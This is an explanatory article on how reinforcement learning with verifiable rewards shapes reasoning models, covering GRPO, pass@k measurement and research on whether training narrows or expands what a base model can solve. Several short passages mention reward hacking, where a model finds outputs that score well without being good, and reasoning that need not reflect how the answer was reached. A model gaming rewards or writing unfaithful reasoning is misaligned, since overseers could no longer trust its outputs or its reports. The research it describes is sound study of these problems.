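# Reasoning rigidity in language models trained by reinforcement learning

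## How a base model is trained to reason, and what "rigidity" means

Reasoning rigidity is an umbrella term for several kinds of inflexibility in reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers usually make a reasoning model by taking a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and rewarding it for correct answers to many practice problems. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with this kind of training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

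Researchers disagree about what the rewards do to a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or only draws on patterns it already had. Other researchers think the model's earlier training determines how much the rewards can add. Another concern is that a model that has learned to repeat whatever earned a reward might lose other approaches, disregard what a problem states, or write reasoning that has little to do with its answer.

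### Pretraining

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model passes through a huge collection of text and at every position assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, for a text of T tokens, as

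log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

averaged over the whole collection. Each term is the log-probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum marks an answer as right or wrong. A textbook's worked solution and a forum post with a slip in its third line are both just text to predict, so the model comes to give some probability to good ways of solving a problem and some to bad ones.

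The Allen Institute for AI has documented the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question answering, and finally a stage on long documents. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports similar proportions, with 7.1 trillion tokens followed by about 100 billion weighted towards science and reasoning. For the larger Olmo 3 model, these three stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and the training that followed took about nine days.

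The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and examples of step-by-step thinking into their midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A base model may therefore have seen plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, and what it "could already do" depends partly on its training data.

Researchers also use "base model" loosely, for whatever model the reinforcement learning started from. Yue and colleagues start from base models in the strict sense in their mathematics experiments. For code and for problems with images, they follow common practice and start from models that have already had further training.

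### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may answer it or write another exam question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer by imitating chosen examples, each a prompt paired with a good response. The calculation is much like that of pretraining, but the training raises the probability of the response given the prompt.

For a reasoning model, the responses include long worked solutions. When a stronger model supplies them, researchers call the procedure distillation. Because the solutions come from outside the model, SFT can show it a method that it would never have produced by itself. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that copying human solutions limits a model to the quality of those solutions and keeps it from exploring approaches that people would not take.

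Many developers then add preference tuning, which shifts the model towards the better of two responses to the same prompt. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and each attempt receives a numerical reward. Training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check assigns the reward. Yue and colleagues define this check as a function that takes a problem and the model's output and returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The aim of training is to maximise the average reward over problems and attempts.

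In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the number from the box and compares it with 77. For a programming task, a program runs the model's code on test cases, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. A request to explain opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so for such prompts developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. This older method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

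The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which used it for the last stage of a fine-tuning recipe. Lambert, who worked on that project, recalls that the team first meant to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. That name would have been too narrow, since a programming task can have many correct solutions, all of which pass a good set of tests.

Automatic checks take little compute, and they also avoid the errors that a learned reward model makes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the noise from these errors as a reason not to use a reward model wherever a program can check correctness. DeepSeek's developers had a related concern about reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. They used a correctness reward together with a format reward for placing the reasoning between two markers.

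Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. An attempt that contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Developers accept this because grading every step is difficult, and some welcome it because it leaves the model free to find its own methods. As a result, the reward does not directly require the written steps to be the ones that produce the answer.

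The stages need not come in the usual order. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to a base model, which is now called "zero RL". For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand example conversations, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Zero RL appeals to researchers who want to know what the rewards contribute, because the base model and the trained model differ only by reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on examples. Commercial developers have moved towards training on a broader range of tasks. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies RLVR after SFT, in a single stage that covers mathematics, code, web search, office work and safety, among other areas.

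### From rewards to changes in the model

A reward of 1 for solving a problem is more informative when the model nearly always fails that problem than when it nearly always solves it. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* illustrates this with a chef whose customers normally rate the food 7 out of 10. A new dish that gets a 9 has an advantage of +2.

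The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains the expected reward from a second model, typically about as large as the one in training. DeepSeek's researchers removed this second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

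A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Either way, the eight advantages add up to zero, so the total encouragement for the two correct attempts equals the total discouragement for the six wrong ones.

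When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and tokens in the six wrong ones less probable, including any sensible steps in the wrong attempts. GRPO limits the change by comparing each token's new probability with its old one and no longer rewarding a shift once the ratio leaves a set range. It usually also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

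Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages when nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, whereas if four succeed, each gets +1, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

Now suppose all eight attempts are wrong. Every reward is zero and so is the mean, so the numerator is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is zero too, and programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the computing time used on the problem. The same happens when all eight attempts are correct. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this gradient vanishing in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for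 Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*. The gradient is the direction in which training moves the parameters.

If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time. With groups of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used for R1, this rises to about 28%. If the model solves the problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, a group of eight gives it something to learn from less than 1% of the time.

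*DeepSeekMath* compares SFT with GRPO. Both methods change the probabilities of the tokens in a text, and a weight scales each change. SFT uses text from a fixed set of examples and a weight that is always 1, while GRPO uses text that the model itself writes and a weight that varies with the reward. GRPO therefore cannot directly raise the probability of a solution that the model never writes. Training might still lead to new solutions, because all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, and many small changes might together make probable a chain of steps that the base model would practically never have put together. Much of the dispute among researchers is about whether this happens.

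### Counting what a model can solve

To compare a model before and after training, researchers need to separate how often it succeeds from whether it can succeed at all. The standard metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the model's accuracy with one attempt. With k in the hundreds, average pass@k over a set of problems approximates the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts.

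The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k attempts and see whether one passes. This gives noisy results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who took the measure over from earlier work on program synthesis, introduced a better estimate. They draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

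where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is correct. Of the six possible pairs, three include the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the measured success rate p is biased in general. In the case of four attempts it gives 0.44, which is too low. Because (1 − p)^k curves upwards as a function of p, chance errors in the measured rate make the probability of failure look larger on average than it is. The difference becomes small with many attempts. For 50 correct attempts out of 200, the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94, which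 is the shortcut's value, while the unbiased formula gives 0.948.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study which problems a model can solve given enough attempts. The score doesn't measure how useful a model is, because a user who receives a hundred answers, one of them right, still has to find the right one. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best attempt.

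Frequency and reach can move in opposite directions. Imagine a test with two problems. A base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and B in none. Average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, and anyone who looks at single attempts will see a much better model. With more attempts the picture changes:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
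|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 50.0% |

The trained model's average levels off after a few attempts, because by then it has almost certainly solved A and it will never solve B. The base model's average keeps rising because each attempt gives it another small chance of solving B, and from seven attempts onward its average is higher than the trained model's. This is what researchers mean when they say that pass@k curves cross.

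Problem A in the example shows sharpening, in which probability moves towards an answer that the model could already produce. Problem B shows a loss of support, where support is the set of solutions to which a model gives more than a negligible probability. The definition needs a threshold because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so enough attempts would eventually produce almost any solution. In practice, the threshold depends on how many attempts a laboratory can run.

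The opposite change, an expansion of support, would occur on a third problem, C, that the base model never solves and the trained model solves in 20% of its attempts. Each model could then solve two of the three problems, so with enough attempts both averages would approach 67%. The trained model would have gained one problem and lost another, but we could see this only by comparing the two models problem by problem, not from the average at large k.

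### Three meanings of rigidity

The loss of problem B corresponds to one common idea of rigidity, a narrowed range of strategies. A model with this trait approaches a problem in much the same way on every attempt, so researchers have to compare several attempts to observe it. They usually use terms other than "reasoning rigidity" for it. Le and colleagues describe diversity collapse, in which a model settles on a single reasoning pattern across its attempts. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) uses a closer term in its "cognitive-rigidity hypothesis", the idea that a model's internal processing locks onto one line of thought too early.

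*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "reasoning rigidity" to describe a model taking in an unusual condition stated in a problem, then overriding it in favour of a familiar solution. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, and from prompt brittleness, in which small changes of wording produce unstable answers. Comparing the solution with the text of the problem can reveal rigidity, even in a single attempt.

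*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the same phrase to mean that a model's answer stays the same when someone alters its written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty test for this by removing steps. This meaning concerns faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. They also use the term "output rigidity" for models that write hardly any reasoning even when instructed to. The test cannot be run on these models because there are no steps to remove.

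These effects can occur separately. A model that solves every geometry problem with coordinates has a narrow range of strategies, yet it may follow every condition in the problem, and its answer may depend on every line it writes. Another model may vary its methods freely and still replace an unusual condition with the usual one in each of them. A third may give the right answer to an altered puzzle but attach an explanation that played no part in finding it. The effects could have a common cause, and Jang and colleagues discuss earlier work on the narrowing of solutions when they consider why models override conditions. But using the word "rigidity" for all three is not evidence of a common cause, which would have to be shown separately.

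### Two ways for a base model's strength to last

The claim that a base model's strength outlasts reinforcement learning is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that a base model has wider coverage than the trained model made from it, as in the example with problems A and B. Testing this requires comparing the same model's pass@k curves before and after training, with k large enough to show whether they cross.

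"Rigidity" may also mean that stronger base models stay ahead of weaker ones after all of them have been trained. Suppose one base model solves 40% of a test on the first try and another solves 20%, and the same RLVR training raises their scores to 70% and 50%. The stronger base model has kept its lead, but these scores don't show whether either model lost coverage during training, and both might have gained it.

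Even if a base model has wider coverage than its trained version, a stronger base model may not stay ahead of a weaker one after training. Both could stop solving some problems they had rarely solved before, and the weaker one could still overtake the stronger on the first try, perhaps because its pretraining data suited the practice problems better. To test whether the order persists, researchers have to put several base models through the same training and compare the results. Developers have a reason to spend more on pretraining if a strong base model stays ahead. They also have a reason to change the reinforcement learning, or to sample from the base model as well, if the base model has wider coverage than its trained version.

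## The view that reinforcement learning selects from what the base model can do

Some researchers think that RLVR improves a model mainly by making it give its good answers more often. On this view, the base model could already write those answers, but mixed in with many bad ones. Given enough attempts, the base model should therefore solve nearly every problem that the trained model solves. New abilities would have to come from elsewhere, such as more pretraining or training on a stronger model's solutions.

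The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. In all three areas, the trained model did better when the models had few attempts at each problem, but the base model did better when they had many.

### Comparing models over many attempts

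For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 base model with 8 billion. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection whose developers had applied GRPO directly to each base model, rewarding only correct answers. The study also included two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong scores on AIME, a difficult American school competition. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME. Models made 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions.

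The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts, then took the lead on every test set. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them.

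The code experiments used CodeR1-Zero, with 7 billion parameters, and DeepCoder-14B. For problems with images, Yue and colleagues themselves trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions with diagrams, then tested it on two other sets after removing the multiple-choice questions. The curves crossed in the same way. In their conference talk, they extended the comparison to models of up to 72 billion parameters and said that a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model they considered close to the frontier, also fitted the pattern.

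An apparent crossing between pass@k curves can result from which problems a test happens to contain. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including the four from SimpleRL-Zoo, on the same 1,000 mathematics problems at the usual limits on response length. Only one crossing met the statistical criterion, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models at once.

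The base model's lead could also come from lucky guesses. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that makes a thousand attempts might hit it without any valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 such grade-school problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for five out of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four out of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that luck explains the base model's lead. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the code results, since a program has to pass every test.

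The two models mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

### How likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers

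Two models can solve the same problem by different methods, so overlapping lists of solved problems don't show that the reasoning is the same. To compare the reasoning, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a response of T tokens to a problem x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · [log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)] )

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token in advance. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

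Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model. They then computed the base model's perplexity on both sets. Perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the trained model's responses resembled what the base model was most likely to write. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

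Two problems are very few for such a broad conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide rare choices. Suppose the trained model writes 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives five of them a probability of only 1% each. Perplexity would be about 2% higher than if the base model gave those five a probability of 100%, yet the base model would produce all five only about once in ten billion tries. Low perplexity shows that the base model finds most of the text probable, but the few tokens that make a solution work might still be improbable. For this reason, other researchers have experimented with replacing individual tokens.

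### Six algorithms and longer training

The results might have reflected a weakness of GRPO. Yue and colleagues therefore trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with six algorithms, using 2,000 competition problems and eight attempts per problem. They tested the models on 821 similar problems that they had kept out of training:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
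| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |

Every algorithm more than doubled the first-try success rate, and none changed coverage by much. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as a rough ceiling, the first-try score a model would reach if it reliably solved every problem the base model solves at least once in 256 tries. The trained models' first-try scores were 41 to 45 points below that ceiling.

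These figures are stronger evidence that RLVR makes few new problems solvable than that it makes others unsolvable. Three of the six algorithms finished a fraction of a point above the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500, a separate test set.

The loss appeared with longer training. The GRPO row shows the model after 150 training steps. Between then and step 450, its pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the practice problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the 821 unseen problems, where pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues also sampled from a trained model with more randomness, to match the variety of the base model's output. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

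### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it: Oat-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, and a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts. The base model could therefore learn a wider range of solutions than it started with, but it learned them from a stronger model's text rather than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

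Oat-Zero and the distilled model differ in many ways besides the training method, including the problems they were trained on. Later studies compared SFT and reinforcement learning from the same starting model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by SFT and one by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the first try, the DAPO version matched or beat the SFT version on all five test sets for which the paper gives full curves. With 256 attempts, the DAPO version solved 55.2% of the Minerva problems, against 63.2% for the base model and 66.9% for the SFT version. It came out ahead on AIME 2024, by one problem.

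Chen Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the SFT version was ahead of the base model throughout. Because these versions share a base model and were tested on far more problems, they provide stronger evidence than most of the public models that the base model really does overtake GRPO-trained models as attempts increase.

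### Why training might reach only what the model samples

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on support, the set of solutions within a model's practical reach. RLVR is usually "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from attempts that its current version has written. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, and a rare correct solution will often be missing from it.
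2. The update makes the correct attempts more probable, but no reward acts directly on a correct solution that is absent from the group.
3. The updated model writes the next group. Correct solutions that were already common now take up more of the attempts, which leaves less room for rare ones.
4. A solution that the base model hardly ever writes will probably be missing from every group, and training will end without having rewarded it.

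Suppose a model sees a problem ten times during training and makes 16 attempts each time. A solution that the base model writes once in 100,000 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of appearing in those 160 attempts if its probability stays the same. *MInTRL* (2026) similarly concludes from its theory that, with a limited number of attempts, on-policy training behaves as if correct solutions too rare to be seen carried no reward.

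### Counting gains and losses

To test this, Wu and colleagues checked whether the starting model and the trained model each give a correct solution a probability above a threshold ε. There are four possible outcomes: preservation (both models do), shrinkage (only the starting model does), expansion (only the trained model does) and "out of support" (neither does).

Nobody can list every correct solution, so Wu and colleagues count the problems a model has access to, meaning those where at least one of its attempts passes the check. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects, except for the last model in the table, which was allowed 256. Most of the starting models had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions, so they were not strictly base models.

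| Trained model | Preservation | Shrinkage | Expansion | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OVR-7B (problems with images) | 781 | 4 | 3 | 516 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

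Among the problems that either model solved, preservation is by far the most common result, and losses outnumber gains in every row. ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long in the hope of finding new strategies, but it gained 48 problems and lost 175.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Two equally capable models would still each solve a few problems that the other missed, because some problems are solved only rarely, and gains and losses would be about equal. The 23 losses and 16 gains of Phi-4-reasoning-plus are compatible with that, as are the last two rows, but the 86 losses and 26 gains of Skywork-OR1 are too uneven. Skywork-OR1 still solved 97% of the problems that its starting model could solve, so the narrowing is real but small.

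Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and the curves show the categories clearly. On a task about dice, training made rare successes common. The starting model solved none of the problems within four attempts and all of them within 8,192, while ProRL solved them all within 32. On a task about power functions, the starting model solved every problem within 32 attempts, but ProRL still solved only 90% with 1,024. On a planning task called Boxnet, ProRL solved 49% within 16,384 attempts and the starting model solved 35%.

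The apparent expansion on Boxnet might come from better formatting. The starting model often gave answers in a format that the checker didn't accept. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the checking code to allow for this, but they still list formatting as a possible source of the gains. They also raise the possibility that the starting model could perform the separate steps of a task but rarely got them all right in one attempt.

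Wu and colleagues also found that losses grew with training when they followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5, the losses had risen to 61, and pass@256 had dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%.

### A limit of sampling, not of logic

In its strictest form, the support argument would be that a model can never learn a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true of the training rule, but it excludes nothing. A language model's last step, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. The result is always above zero, so every possible string of tokens has some probability. (Both research teams used a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, but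 that is a choice about how to sample from the model.)

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they set their threshold above zero. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. "Out of support" therefore means "too rare to have shown up so far", and a larger training run could reach solutions that a smaller one would miss.

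Wu and colleagues also work out what an ideal form of reward-based selection would do. It would multiply the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor and reduce the probability of wrong ones to compensate. If the base model solves the problem with probability c, and β sets the strength of the reward, the new probability of success is

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

which is never lower than c. Suppose e^β is 1,000. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts becomes one that the trained model solves about half the time. A success rate of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand. With several thousand attempts per model, the second problem would probably count as expansion, although training had only multiplied a probability that was already there. "Selecting from what the base model can do" and "solving problems that the base model never solved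 in our test" can thus describe the same change.

The formula also means that pure selection would never lower pass@k, for any number of attempts. The losses that Yue and Wu and their colleagues measured must therefore come from how training works in practice, with small groups of attempts and updates that affect many problems at once.

The main weakness in the step-by-step argument is that it treats each solution as if its probability could change only when that solution receives a reward. Because updates are shared across solutions, a reward for checking an equation on an easy problem may make the model more likely to check equations on a hard problem it has never solved. Supporters of ProRL, and researchers who train models to combine simple skills, argue that this can produce new strategies.

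### Later tests

Verma repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B at a cost of about three dollars. Verma calls the starting model a base model, although the model released as Qwen3-14B had already been fine-tuned. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 2.1 points higher, but pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the starting model solved 20 and the trained model 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed to solve.

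A difference of one problem is very weak evidence of narrowing. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so a second run could easily erase or reverse the difference. The lack of any newly solved problem is somewhat stronger evidence, but ten problems give few chances to see one. Verma calls the result decisive only for this training set-up, where it was enough to cancel a longer run, and notes that the ProRL recipe had not been tested.

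Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied 20 released models, all trained from models that already wrote long chains of thought. Yang measured how much of each model's gain in first-try accuracy came from problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and subtracted the reverse cases. This net gain never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Only the trained model had solved 144 of the physics problems, but just 3.5% of these apparent discoveries held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently.

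Several comparisons show few new solutions after training but no clear loss. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% of 120 AIME problems within 256 attempts before training and 66.8% afterwards, a difference of fewer than two problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its trained models kept a lead on programming problems at up to 64 attempts. When Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version 2,048 attempts on one edition of the same programming test, the lead disappeared, with the trained model solving 63.4% and its starting model 64.1%.

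### What might lift the limit

Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in other fields. Yue and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose 37th move in a famous game came from a strategy it had discovered itself. They point to two differences between Go and language models. The first is size. Go has about 10^768 possible courses of play by their estimate, while a language model has around 10^10,000 possible outputs. The second is that a language model starts from pretraining, without which it would almost never earn a reward in so large a space. But pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to familiar patterns, because text that departs far from them is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

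Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might lead to new reasoning. In their experiments, a model writes one answer and is graded once, so it cannot try something, see what happens and revise.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some early evidence on the last suggestion. It compares models that can use tools over several turns. On one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model was about 4 points ahead with 64 attempts, which is the reverse of the usual crossing. The same training made no consistent difference on mathematics problems. A 4-point gap in one category is modest, but Yue and colleagues thought interaction might produce this kind of result.

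*MInTRL* proposes widening exploration by inserting corrections into the model's own attempts, so that training includes solutions the model would rarely write unaided. Corrections can introduce less likely solutions only up to a point, because the model can't learn reliably from text to which it assigns too low a probability. The checkpoint at which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to a model partway through pretraining raised both. Since many of the crossings appear only after 32 attempts, the experiment doesn't show whether the second model would have kept its lead with more attempts.

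## The view that reinforcement learning builds new strategies

Other researchers think that RLVR can combine simple skills, which the model learned in earlier training, into strategies that the base model would almost never produce. Similarly, a child who can multiply single digits and subtract still has to learn how to combine those steps into long division.

To show that reinforcement learning builds new strategies, researchers need a trained model that solves problems its base model fails in a very large number of attempts, using methods the base model lacks. This is hard to show with public models because few people outside the developer know what the pretraining text contained. Several teams have therefore designed artificial tasks that let them control what a model learns before reinforcement learning begins.

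### A task in which a program can check every step

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the most closely controlled of these experiments in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a language with 20 letters and a set of rewriting rules. Each rule allows a letter to expand into a string of two to six letters, or that string to contract back into the letter. For example, if c expands into ae, then ae contracts into c. No two rules share a string, so each string has only one possible contraction.

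The researchers trained a small model from scratch on long, random chains of word rewrites. Each line gave the current word, the rule and the resulting word. The chains had no goal. The researchers generated all the text themselves, so they know that every line applied exactly one rule.

During reinforcement learning, the model received a word made by expanding a target letter several times and had to contract it back to that letter in at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if its lines had the right format, each line began with the word that ended the previous one, and the last word was the target. The reward did not depend on whether the rewrites obeyed the rules of the language, so an illegal shortcut could also earn it.

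The problems came in five levels. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule per line fits within 256 tokens. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps too long, and so on. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test had 16 new problems at each of the five levels. The pretrained model solved the following numbers of them:

| Level | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 256 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
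|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The pretrained model had failed all 32,768 attempts at those levels, so its average success rate was probably below one in 10,000. At that rate, it would solve fewer than 0.2% of the problems within 16 attempts.

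Training also excluded levels 4 and 5, so the model was never rewarded for solving problems that hard. What it learned on easier problems was still enough to solve these harder ones, whereas the support argument implies that their solutions would remain out of reach after training.

### From single rewrites to macros

Suppose that ae contracts into c, and bc contracts into a. A model that applies one rule per line turns bae into bc and then bc into a. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote bae → a in a single line, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. The trained model also made parallel contractions, which apply unrelated rules at once. For example, if dff contracts into b, dffae can become bc in one line. Both shortcuts give the same result as the legal single steps but use fewer tokens, so a solution that was too long can fit within the limit.

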